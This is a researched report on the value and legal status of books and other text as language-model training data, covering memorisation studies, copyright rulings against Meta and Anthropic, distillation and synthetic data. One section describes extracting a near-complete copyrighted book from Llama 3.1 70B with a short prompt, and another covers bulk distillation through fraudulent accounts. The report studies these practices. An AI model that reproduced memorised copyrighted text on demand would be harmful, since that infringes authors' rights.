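*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) used Books3 to estimate what a model gains from having a book's full text. It used the name cloze test, in which a researcher blanks out the only name in a passage of 40 to 60 tokens and asks the model to fill it in without telling it which book the passage comes from. For instance, a model has to supply "Ponyboy" in "Stay gold, ____, stay gold". The passages usually give no clue to the name, and people scored 0% on similar tasks in earlier research, so a model that answers correctly has almost certainly learned the passage, or something very close to it, during training.

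Researchers tested six models on up to 100 passages from each of 12,916 books, about half of which were in Books3. Comparing the two halves directly would have been misleading, because people who upload pirated books do not choose them at random. If they prefer popular books, a model would do better on Books3 titles because the web is full of reviews of them and quotations from them.

To get around this, Jia and Nagaraj used publication years as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a book is in Books3 but should have no other effect on how well a model knows it. Bibliotik's users were most active in certain years, so books from 2011 to 2014 are heavily overrepresented in Books3 and books from after 2018 are scarce. For each year *t*, they calculated:

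*share of year t = number of Books3 books first published in year t ÷ number of books in Books3*

They used this share to predict whether each book was in Books3, then measured how accuracy on the name cloze test changed with the predicted value. This removes any advantage that Books3 titles owe to popularity, as long as popularity does not follow the same pattern across years. The table gives the results.

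| Model | Average score (%) | Gain from Books3 (percentage points) | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 1.1 | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14 | 1.0 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.1 | None detectable |

The relative gains look large because the scores are so low. When a book was in Books3, a model recovered one to three more names per hundred passages. The smallest model gained nothing, which matches the earlier experiments on small models.

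Jia and Nagaraj divided the sample into four groups by number of reviews on Goodreads, a book review site, and found a larger gain for less popular books. They attribute this to substitution. A model can learn the plot and characters of a famous novel from summaries, reviews and fan pages, but the full text may be the only source for an obscure one. Republished news articles were substitutes of the same kind in Fan and colleagues' experiment. For the most popular books, the estimated effect of Books3 was negative. Jia and Nagaraj call this puzzling, and it is a reason to be careful with the method.

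The study controls for popularity and ratings, but not for two ways that publication year distorts the estimated effect of Books3. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so books from 2022 and 2023 were both missing from Books3 and too recent for the model to know, which exaggerates the effect. Very old books make the effect look smaller, because they are mostly absent from Books3 but freely available elsewhere.

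A second problem is that Jia and Nagaraj needed the full text of every book to write the test, and they got it from LibGen. The comparison books were therefore also in a pirated library, and a developer that trained on LibGen would have trained on many of them. Meta trained Llama on LibGen, and The Atlantic reported that court records show OpenAI has used it in the past. This may be why Llama 3.1 70B gained so little from Books3 even though Meta is known to have trained on it. If so, the study underestimates what models gain from pirated books as a whole.

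### Is remembering a book the same as being a better model?

Jia and Nagaraj describe their results as effects on language model performance. Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that their test, filling in a missing name, measures memorisation. The researchers who introduced the test had used it for that purpose. The task is nearly the same as predicting the next token, so it is unusually sensitive to whether the model has trained on that exact passage. Sag sees no reason to think that a model with a better memory for passages in Books3 would also be better at translating, summarising or drafting. He argues that using publication years does not solve this problem, because even a sound estimate would show only the effect on the name test.

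Sag is right about general ability. The study doesn't show that Books3 made GPT-3.5 23% better at anything its users care about, and Jia and Nagaraj concede that their measure is narrow. But knowing what is in a particular book has some value. About 70% of the sampled books with a listed genre are non-fiction, and people do ask chatbots about the contents of books. The results help identify which owners have something that a developer cannot get elsewhere. They suggest that the author of a little-known history is harder to replace than a best-selling novelist, although a model gains very little from either book on its own.

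Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Stacked from One*, compared two methods of teaching models to handle longer documents, with and without Books3 in the additional training data. Leaving it out raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, for both methods. The increase was between 1% and 13%, depending on the method, the test text and its length. The test texts included scientific papers and mathematical proofs, so the benefit of Books3 was not limited to recalling the books themselves. Han and colleagues suggest that professionally written books are better organised and contain less noise than other training text.

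That comparison has flaws. Some of the results without Books3 came from rerunning another team's published code, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap. The models were also versions of Llama 2 that had already learned from Books3 during pretraining. The result still fits the view that books help models handle long texts. Tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag use short questions and would miss that benefit, which may partly explain why Norway's Mímir experiments found that adding fiction lowered a model's total score.

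### How much of a book a model can reproduce

A model that can supply a missing name may be able to recite much more. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books from Books3 and 14 open-weight models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

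*probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀*

Each *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters until they reached the end of the book. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give each token a probability of about 87% on average. To check that chance could not produce such results, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training and on Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books. Almost nothing passed the threshold except copyright notices and famous quotations.

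Most models had memorised very little of most books, and the largest models had typically memorised less than 2% of a book's text. But a few books were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about half of *The Alchemist*. Cooper and colleagues got it to generate an almost exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book by prompting it with only the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D". No model had memorised more than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

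The most thoroughly memorised books tend to be popular, probably because the web contains many copies of their passages. This fits Jia and Nagaraj's finding that Books3 added most to models' knowledge of obscure books. A model may have detailed knowledge of a best-seller without training on a pirated copy, but only slight knowledge of an obscure book even after training on one.

Training choices also affected memorisation. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models of about the same size had memorised 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 49% for Llama. A developer can therefore reduce memorisation without giving up books, for example by removing duplicate passages from the training data or using a method like the Goldfish loss used to train Apertus.

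Memorisation is a bigger legal risk for developers of open-weight models than for companies that run models on their own servers, because every download of the parameters could distribute a copy of a memorised book. Cooper and colleagues note that a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B might count as a million infringing copies of *Harry Potter*, and that a court could order the destruction of the model itself. They see no good policy reason to treat open-weight developers more harshly than others. Their results would make it harder for authors to sue over memorisation as a group, because each book has to be tested separately.

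#### Books behind a paywall

Researchers cannot inspect the parameters of OpenAI's models, but they can test whether the models recognise particular texts. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technology publisher that puts some chapters online and keeps the rest behind a paywall. They showed a model a real paragraph among three paraphrases and asked it to pick the original. If the model did this much more reliably for books published before its training data ended than for later books, they took this as a sign that it had trained on the earlier ones.

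Rosenblat and colleagues report the result as the chance that a model does better on a randomly chosen earlier book than on a randomly chosen later one, where 50% means no difference. For GPT-4o the figure was 82% on paywalled text and 64% on free text. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo it was 54% on paywalled text and 64% on free text. They conclude that OpenAI's use of non-public books had grown. All 34 books were in LibGen, so OpenAI could have got them there.

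This evidence is suggestive but far from proof. The sample is small and the margins of error are wide. Fewer than a fifth of the paragraphs used to test GPT-4o came from books published after its cutoff, so the comparison depends on a handful of titles. GPT-4o picked out the original 78% of the time even in books it could not have seen, which leaves little room for memory to raise its score. Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge that users may have pasted passages into ChatGPT. One of them, Tim O'Reilly, founded the company that publishes the books, so he has an interest in the result. The researchers infer from GPT-4o's recognition of the books that paywalled text is vital to a good model, but the test does not measure how much the books improved it.

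### What Meta's staff wrote about pirated books

Lawsuits produce evidence that no outside test can, because each side has to hand over internal documents. The fullest public account of a developer's thinking about books comes from a lawsuit against Meta by Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and eleven other authors. Judge Vince Chhabria gave this account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025).

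Meta's researchers were eager to get books as training data. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and another that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP". According to The Atlantic, a senior manager wrote that books were "actually more important than web data". One of Meta's expert witnesses explained that books are "long but consistent", keeping to one style and structure for hundreds of pages. That makes them good for teaching a model to keep track of a long conversation or document.

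Meta first tried to license books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, and staff approached several large publishers. They found that individual authors usually hold the right to license a book for AI training, and that no organisation could grant those rights collectively. Publishers who did hold the rights had them only for particular regions. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta's messages, and only one proposed a price.

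While these talks went on, Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether training on the books was worthwhile, intending to license those or similar books if it was. In spring 2023, after failing to get licences, staff took the question to Mark Zuckerberg, and Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. Staff dropped the negotiations once they had confirmed that LibGen contained most of the books they were trying to license. In early 2024, Meta also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries.

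Other messages suggest that difficulty was not Meta's only reason to avoid licensing books. The Atlantic quotes a research scientist who called one possible deal "unreasonably expensive" and a manager who complained that sellers took more than four weeks to deliver. A director of engineering was worried about the legal defence, and wrote that if Meta licensed even one book, "we won't be able to lean into fair use strategy". Paying for some books would make it harder for Meta to argue that no market for such licences exists, so it had a reason to avoid licensing even at a fair price.

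The messages show that people who built leading models thought books were worth a lot of trouble and some legal risk. They do not show how much worse Llama would have been without books. The employees were racing to catch up with ChatGPT, and the authors' lawyers chose which messages to emphasise. A decision to take something for free is also weaker evidence of its value than a decision to buy it. The $100 million that Meta discussed spending is better evidence, although Meta did not spend it. In the same order, Chhabria cites Meta's estimate that it would earn $2 billion to $3 billion from generative AI in 2025, so $100 million would have been about 3% to 5% of that year's generative AI revenue.

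### Two judges, two rulings

Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, two days after Judge William Alsup of the same court ruled in a similar case brought against Anthropic. Both judges found that training a language model on books can be fair use, but they disagreed about almost everything else, according to *Copywrong* (2025), a commentary by the law firm MBHB.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Alsup held that companies may train on books they have legally purchased but may not rely on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). He was not worried that models would produce books that compete with the authors' own, and compared the effect to "training schoolchildren to write well".

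Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy", because a single person can use a model to generate countless competing books with hardly any effort. In his view, the harm from so many new books matters more than anything else in the case, and training on copyrighted books without permission will probably be illegal "in many circumstances". He gave less weight to piracy, which might count against a developer but could not settle the question by itself, since fair use exists to decide whether unauthorised copying is lawful.

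Meta won because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. They said that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert had got it to output more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. Cooper and colleagues' results are broadly consistent with this, except that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of one plaintiff's book, Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, when prompted with longer passages. The plaintiffs also said that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for AI training, but Chhabria ruled that copyright does not entitle them to that market. They offered no evidence of the harm he considered most important, that AI-written books would reduce sales of their own.

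Chhabria called the claim that rulings against developers would stop the technology "ridiculous". If copyrighted books are as necessary as developers say, he wrote, the companies will find a way to pay for them. This is persuasive for a company like Meta, which expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars over the next decade, but much less so for a university or a small non-profit, which cannot borrow against future revenue. Chhabria noted that where copying harms the market for a book, it could matter a great deal whether the copier is a business or an academic project. He decided the case on other grounds, so he did not settle how much.

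Neither ruling binds other courts. Chhabria's applies only to the thirteen authors, and their claim that Meta also distributed pirated books while downloading them was still to be decided. Hogan Lovells' *Kadrey et. Al. v. Meta Platforms Inc* lists the case as active. Alsup's ruling will not reach an appeals court, because Anthropic settled. The appellate decision of September 2026 against a legal search startup binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and not those in California, where most large developers are based.

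### The Anthropic settlement

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated copies it had downloaded from LibGen and a second shadow library, Pirate Library Mirror. US law lets the owner of a registered copyright claim statutory damages without proving a loss. The court told authors that these damages ranged from $200 to $150,000 per work. With nearly half a million books at issue, even modest awards would have added up to a very large sum.

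Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over book piracy. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* described it as the largest copyright recovery in US history. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms.

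The settlement covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of them and had filed only 350 valid, on-time requests to opt out, covering 1,802 works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan that each claimed work will receive about $3,127 after lawyers' fees and costs. Unclaimed works raise the payment for the others. Authors may have to share the money with a publisher. The $3,000 figure is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750 and, according to the Authors Guild, about ten times the most that the failed Google Books settlement would have paid for a book.

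To qualify, a book needed a standard commercial identifier and a US copyright registration made in time. Many foreign and self-published books did not qualify. The list of qualifying books had 482,460 works, a small number compared with the 7.5 million books in LibGen. Owners of books not on the list received nothing but kept the right to sue.

In return, the agreement releases Anthropic only from claims about copying and training on the listed books before 25 August 2025. It gives Anthropic no right to use them afterwards, and authors can still sue over anything its models output. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. It stated that no part of either pirated library was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If that is correct, the company paid $1.5 billion mainly for books that had contributed nothing to its products, and the settlement is very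 weak evidence of what books are worth for training.

### A price per word

Converting the settlement to a rate still allows a comparison with licences. Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,460 works gives $3,109 per work. The price per word depends on the length of the book, so the table uses an assumed typical length of 80,000 words, along with a shorter and a longer one. It converts words to tokens using the usual rule of thumb that an English token is about three quarters of a word.

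| Assumed length of a book | Price per word | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 words | 6.2 cents | $46,600 |
| 80,000 words | 3.9 cents | $29,100 |
| 120,000 words | 2.6 cents | $19,400 |

If the books average 80,000 words each, they contain about 39 billion words, or 51 billion tokens, equal to about 5% of the text Comma-1T trained on. At the same price per token, a trillion tokens would cost $29 billion. The 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3 would cost over a trillion dollars, which no developer could pay and nobody has demanded.

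The settlement rate is a poor guide to what a licence should cost. Statutory damages apply per work, regardless of its length or how useful it is to a model. They are meant partly to punish and deter, which pushes the amount above a normal price. But both sides were unsure of the outcome, and the authors accepted far less than the legal maximum because they might have lost at trial or on appeal. Meta's abandoned $100 million licensing budget gives a very different figure. Spread over as many books as the settlement covers, it would have come to $207 per book, or about a quarter of a cent per word.

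Buying copies would be far cheaper still. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer in the United States could buy each book, scan it and train on it without asking permission. At an assumed $20 a copy, the books in the settlement would cost less than $10 million, or 0.025 cents per word, plus scanning. A medium-sized company could afford a useful library at that price, but the approach works only as long as other courts follow Alsup and not Chhabria. It also does little for a team building a fully open model, because buying a book does not give the team the right to publish its text in a training dataset.

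For a small developer, the damages are more alarming than the price of licences, because the statutory minimum per work is the same for a start-up as for Meta. Anyone who trained on Books3 copied about 196,000 books. If owners had registered all of them in time, damages would total $147 million at the usual minimum of $750 per book, or $39 million at $200, the lowest figure in the range. Many of the books will not qualify and many owners will never sue, but Presser, in trying to give independent developers the same data as OpenAI, exposed them to claims that only a company of OpenAI's size could survive.

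## Using other models' outputs or weights in place of licensed text

A small developer that can't afford licences or a copyright judgment can still build a capable model by using one that someone else trained. It can continue training an open-weight model, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or use a model to generate new training text from a collection it is permitted to use. All three cost far less than collecting trillions of tokens, but the other model was nearly always trained on unlicensed text.

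### Warm starts from open-weight models

In a warm start, a developer downloads an existing model's parameters and continues pretraining on its own, much smaller collection of text. The new text only has to supply what the original model lacks, such as a national language or the knowledge of a profession. The developer usually then trains the model on example instructions, because the extra pretraining can erase its ability to follow instructions.

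*Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) describes a project of this kind that needed only four Nvidia H100 processors. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and made one pass through the team's Macedonian text. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish model, cites successful examples in Basque, Estonian, Kazakh and Setswana.

A Swedish project shows what a developer gains and loses by building on another company's model. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) made BonLM by continuing to train Ministral 3, an open-weight family from the French company Mistral, on the archive of the publisher Bonnier News, where Borggren works. After cleaning, the archive held 14.6 million articles, or 8.5 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Comma-1T trained on. The table gives average scores on six editorial tasks, such as writing headlines and answering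 general-knowledge quizzes, and on seven general tests of Swedish.

| Model | Training | Editorial tasks | General Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 6.7B | From scratch, Scandinavian languages | 18.4 | 21.7 |
| Apertus 8B | From scratch, many languages | 39.6 | 48.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Starting point for BonLM | 41.6 | 58.7 |
| BonLM 8B, all parameters adjusted | Ministral, then the news archive | 44.1 | 45.9 |
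| BonLM 8B, few parameters adjusted | Ministral, then the news archive | 44.5 | 57.4 |

Ministral scored more than twice as high as GPT-SW3 on both sets of tests before any training on the archive, though some of that gap comes from better methods, since GPT-SW3 is older. The archive then added about three points on the editorial tasks, but most of the benefit was in factual knowledge. On a separate set of questions about Sweden, the better BonLM version's score rose from 20.6 to 42.2. This is a much clearer benefit than Norway's Mímir project found when it added publishers' text after a warm start, perhaps because the Swedish tests cover the sort of facts that newspapers report.

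A model can also lose existing abilities during a warm start. When Borggren and colleagues trained a smaller Ministral model on news alone, its editorial score fell from 39.7 to 37.0. It rose to 41.5 instead when they mixed in code, English and general Swedish from Common Corpus, each 10% of the tokens. At the larger size, adjusting all the parameters lowered the model's score on general Swedish by 13 points. LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, lowered it by about one.

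Extra pretraining may not improve a model's performance in a language with very little text. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) adapts Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to Wolof, which is spoken mainly in Senegal. The model's average score over a range of tasks was 0.31 before adaptation and 0.35 after instruction training. With continued pretraining on raw Wolof text before the instruction training, it scored 0.30.

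#### What the new model inherits

A developer that starts training from another model's weights does not have to copy the unlicensed text itself, but the new model keeps what the old one learned from that text, including any memorised passages. A developer that publishes an adapted version therefore takes on the risk Cooper and colleagues describe, that each download could distribute a copy of a memorised book.

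*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) extends this reasoning by treating a model's parameters as a compressed copy of the training text, or a work derived from it, and an adapted model as a further derivative. On this view, the EU's text and data mining exception could cover training the first model but not making later works from it, so a small developer that adapts a model might face more legal risk than the large one that trained it. The theory is hard to reconcile with the finding that most models have memorised very little of most books. It is more plausible for the few works that a model can reproduce at length.

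A developer could avoid the problem by starting from Comma, which was trained only on permitted text. But the developer would inherit Comma's weakness in everyday knowledge and start well behind current open-weight models of a similar size.

### Distilling a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that in the original method, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible output. Companies rarely reveal those probabilities for their best models, so developers now usually send the teacher a large set of prompts and save its answers, along with its reasoning where that is visible. They throw out the bad answers and train the student on the rest. Some also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts.

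Developers can improve a model with a small number of examples from another model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Even when an answer is expensive, a team pays for it only once and can train on it repeatedly.

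But Qwen2.5 had already been pretrained, and a few thousand answers could not have taught it language or general knowledge. Distillation at this scale improves an already capable model, so someone must first pretrain one.

Even the largest distillation campaigns collect far fewer tokens than pretraining uses. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since late 2024. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14 to 36 trillion that developers now use for pretraining. A model surely learns more from a frontier model's worked solution than from a web page of the same length, so comparing token counts understates the benefit of distillation, but distilled answers clearly do not replace the web as a source of general knowledge.

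It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to the strongest Chinese models. Sokhansanj cites Anthropic's count of exchanges with its Claude models: 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and only 150,000 by DeepSeek, whose models are among China's best. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service, so the count is weak evidence that DeepSeek relied less on distillation overall.

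### Writing new text from a permitted collection

Synthetic text is training text written by a model. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, distinguishes two ways of producing it. A developer can ask a large model to write textbooks or stories from what that model learned in training, which is large-scale distillation. Or the developer can have a small model rephrase an existing document, for instance as questions and answers. The facts then come mainly from the document, and the rephrasing model supplies the form.

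Rephrasing works well for web text. DatologyAI trained models with eight billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. The one whose training data included BeyondWeb's rephrased text averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for one trained on an ordinary web collection. Some of that gain probably comes from the source pages, since the company rephrased carefully selected pages, while the ordinary collection was only lightly filtered. The lead was 2.6 points over a model trained on Nvidia's synthetic text, which was a stronger baseline. A rephrasing model with three billion parameters did almost as well as one with eight billion, which makes the method practical for small teams.

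Rephrased text seems to work best as a supplement. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared about 600 models with up to three billion parameters and found that the best mixtures contained roughly 30% rephrased text. Models trained on rephrased text alone learned no faster than models trained on web text, and those trained only on synthetic textbooks did worse.

Developers have used the method at large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mixture for which DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. *KORMo* (2025) describes a Korean model whose developers also started from web collections when they generated Korean text with open-weight models. A model trained on a rephrased page might be less likely to reproduce the original wording, but the developer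 has still copied an unlicensed page.

#### Starting from Wikipedia

Starting from permitted text removes that objection. *It's All Training* (2026), from Pleias and several universities, describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. The articles contain about 80 million tokens, so the team expanded them roughly a thousandfold.

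The team began by training two helper models on examples from an unnamed frontier model. One helper, based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, wrote questions about each passage. The team randomly varied the question type, language and imagined user, because a single large model tends to produce similar questions even when the instructions vary. The other helper used the passage and a related one to write an answer with its reasoning. A fifth of the questions were absurd, ambiguous or unanswerable, so that the trained model would learn to refuse or express doubt. Qwen3 8B helped to produce arithmetic problems.

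The team then trained a model with about 600 million parameters on 158 billion tokens, about two passes through SYNTH. On 22 multiple-choice benchmarks it averaged about 42%, 4.7 points lower than Qwen3 0.6B, which Alibaba trained on over 200 times as many tokens. On eight tests with open-ended answers, the gap was only 0.7 points.

For a developer limited to permitted text, the most useful comparison is between the SYNTH model and an identical model trained on English Wikipedia itself. The Wikipedia model made about 17 passes through nine billion tokens, then received brief instruction training. The SYNTH model beat it by at least 16 points on the multiple-choice tests and 11 on the open-ended ones, so training on varied rewrites of a small collection appears to work much better than repeating the original text. But the Wikipedia model is a weak baseline, since it scored no better than guessing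 on MMLU, and the team did not run the same comparison against a strong general web collection such as DCLM.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that combining real documents with many rephrased versions of each one improved the accuracy of a model with 300 million parameters. This supports the idea that rewriting can make a fixed amount of text more useful for training.

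Rewriting can't supply facts missing from the original articles unless the helper models add them. When the SYNTH team asked its largest model about subjects from its Wikipedia articles, the model declined to answer 20% of the time. For subjects outside those articles, it declined 67% of the time, and the share of its checkable claims that were correct fell from 82% to 62%. A web-trained model with a similar running cost declined 7% of the questions about outside subjects and was right 81% of the time. Wikipedia also lacks much of the everyday prose that Comma needed, although the SYNTH team added 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly recipes and practical advice.

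Limited coverage matters less for a narrow purpose. The team turned about 93 million tokens of telecommunications standards and Wikipedia articles into 460 million synthetic tokens. Its small model's accuracy on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7% after training on them. Synthetic text can also help with languages that have little text available. *BhashaKritika* (2025) reports that synthetic text in Indian languages was an effective substitute for web text in the continued training of a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

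SYNTH still depends indirectly on unlicensed text, because Gemma, Qwen and most probably the frontier model were trained on it. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no outside teacher. A developer trains a model on the relations between documents in its own collection, then uses it to write new, related documents. If the collection contained only permitted text, the synthetic text would also derive only from permitted text. A developer could also instruction-train Comma on permitted examples and use it for rephrasing, since a rephrasing model doesn't need to be large. Either approach would need testing at scale.

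### Do outputs inherit the legal status of the training data?

Kandpal and colleagues left model-generated text out of the Common Pile. Other groups had released such text under open licences, but the Common Pile team considered it unsettled whether anyone may choose the licence for the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. Willison (2024) raised a similar concern when Pleias added more than 30 billion synthetic words to the training data of an earlier set of models. He wrote that if the models that produced those words had themselves been trained on unlicensed text, this "could be seen as a form of copyright laundering".

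Nguyen and colleagues take the opposite view in MixtureVitae. They put synthetic text in the lowest-risk category, alongside public domain works, if the generating model and the text's source material both had permissive licences. They do not require that the model was trained on permitted text. The choice greatly affected ability. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 53% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, while the one trained on the Comma mixture solved 6%.

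The law probably favours Nguyen and colleagues in most cases. Copyright protects an author's expression, not the underlying facts, and most model outputs do not closely resemble any particular training document. Philipp (2026) concludes in *From Prompt to Clone* that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing US law. The opposing compression theory would make every output a derivative of the training data, extending the original owners' rights to synthetic text. Almost every piece of AI-written text would then need permission from millions of people, and no business using a chatbot could comply.

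A developer can search for outputs that recite a protected passage and delete them. An AI company probably cannot license its model's text in the ordinary sense, because US copyright covers AI-generated work only where a human contributed enough of the authorship.

Even if training on a model's outputs is legal, most of the people whose writing was used to train that model never consented. Kandpal and colleagues wanted a collection of text whose owners had agreed to its reuse. Their rule is stricter than the law seems likely to require, but a developer needs a rule of that kind to claim that a model does not depend, even indirectly, on unlicensed text.

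### Terms of service and the dispute with China

Contracts are a more immediate obstacle than copyright. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises developers to check the licence of a model that generates training text as carefully as they would check the licence of the human-written text it replaces. The safest choice is an open-weight model whose licence allows other models to be trained on its output, though it will usually be weaker than the frontier models.

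Legal scholars disagree about how much force the terms have. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract law "the real battleground". But Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the terms are hard to enforce because copyright gives little protection to a model's weights or outputs. Breach is common. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". A small developer is less able to take this risk, because losing access to a supplier could hurt it badly even without a court ruling.

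The terms also create an imbalance that Sokhansanj criticises. Leading companies trained on other people's text, mostly without permission, yet want to stop others from learning from their models. The two positions are legally compatible, because one rests on copyright exceptions and the other on contract, but together they let the companies benefit from open access to text while bearing few of its drawbacks.

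In 2026, distillation became a dispute between governments. According to AsiaOne, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official familiar with the talks said Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. In September the three US security agencies published their accusations, but acknowledged that distillation itself is a legitimate research technique.

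The accusations involve deception as well as training on answers. Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Sokhansanj argues that governments should target this kind of deception instead of creating new rights over model outputs. This matters for small developers because a broad ban would also apply to an American start-up or a European university that distills a model openly. Even without new laws, companies that watch for bulk collection may block a small team that sends thousands of similar prompts for honest reasons.

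### If strong open-weight models stop appearing

Warm starts and permissively licensed teachers depend on companies continuing to give away valuable models. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reports research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue on the use of models between May and September 2025. They found that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release, usually caught up within 13 weeks, and cost 87% less to run.

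Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, argues that the supply of open-weight models is eroding. Meta, whose Llama models have been the starting point for many national projects, did not release the weights of its Muse Spark models. Alibaba was releasing more models first, or only, through its own paid service. The licence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 requires large commercial users to display the model's name. DeepSeek, however, made its licence more permissive.

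Events since then have been better than Alderson feared, because the weights of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max are available. But those models are of little use for a warm start. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill almost nine times the memory of the four processors the Macedonian team used. Small developers need a steady supply of good models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters, and a company can stop releasing those at any time. It cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, but an old model's knowledge goes out of date.

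Publicly funded models would be the fallback. The Swedish results give a rough idea of how much switching would have lowered performance in 2026. The first version of Apertus 8B scored two points below Ministral 3 8B on the editorial tasks and ten points below it on general Swedish.

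## What licences have cost: the record of deals

A small developer that adapts or distils someone else's model avoids paying for text, but depends on what other companies choose to release. It could instead license text from the owners. AI companies have signed dozens of agreements with publishers and other owners since 2023, but hardly any of the parties have published a price. Most of what outsiders know about prices comes from press reports, a few company filings and sellers who were willing to talk.

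### How sellers price data

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, list 24 arrangements made between 2020 and 2025, covering text, images, music, video, satellite pictures and medical records. They sort the payments into five pricing methods.

| Method | What the buyer pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each book, song or minute of video | HarperCollins books at $5,000 a title |
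| Aggregate licence | Access to a whole archive or feed for a period | Reddit's posts, about $60 million a year |
| Service | Labelling, cleaning or checking of existing data | The annotation company Scale AI |
| Commissioning | New material made to order | Mercor, which hires experts to write for AI labs |
| Open commons | Nothing, because public money or volunteers fund the data | Common Crawl |

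The paper ranks a different method fifth, implicit exchange, in which people hand over data by using a free service. Its example is Reddit, whose users wrote posts without pay. The terms of service gave Reddit the right to the posts, and Reddit sold Google access to them.

Per-unit prices suit works that are easy to count and roughly alike. Large companies mostly buy aggregate licences, which suit sellers with too much text to be worth counting. The fee normally covers a fixed term, which fits training poorly because a developer can stop showing a newspaper's articles on the day a contract ends but cannot easily remove them from a model it has already trained. The contracts are secret, so outsiders do not know whether sellers let developers keep such models in service.

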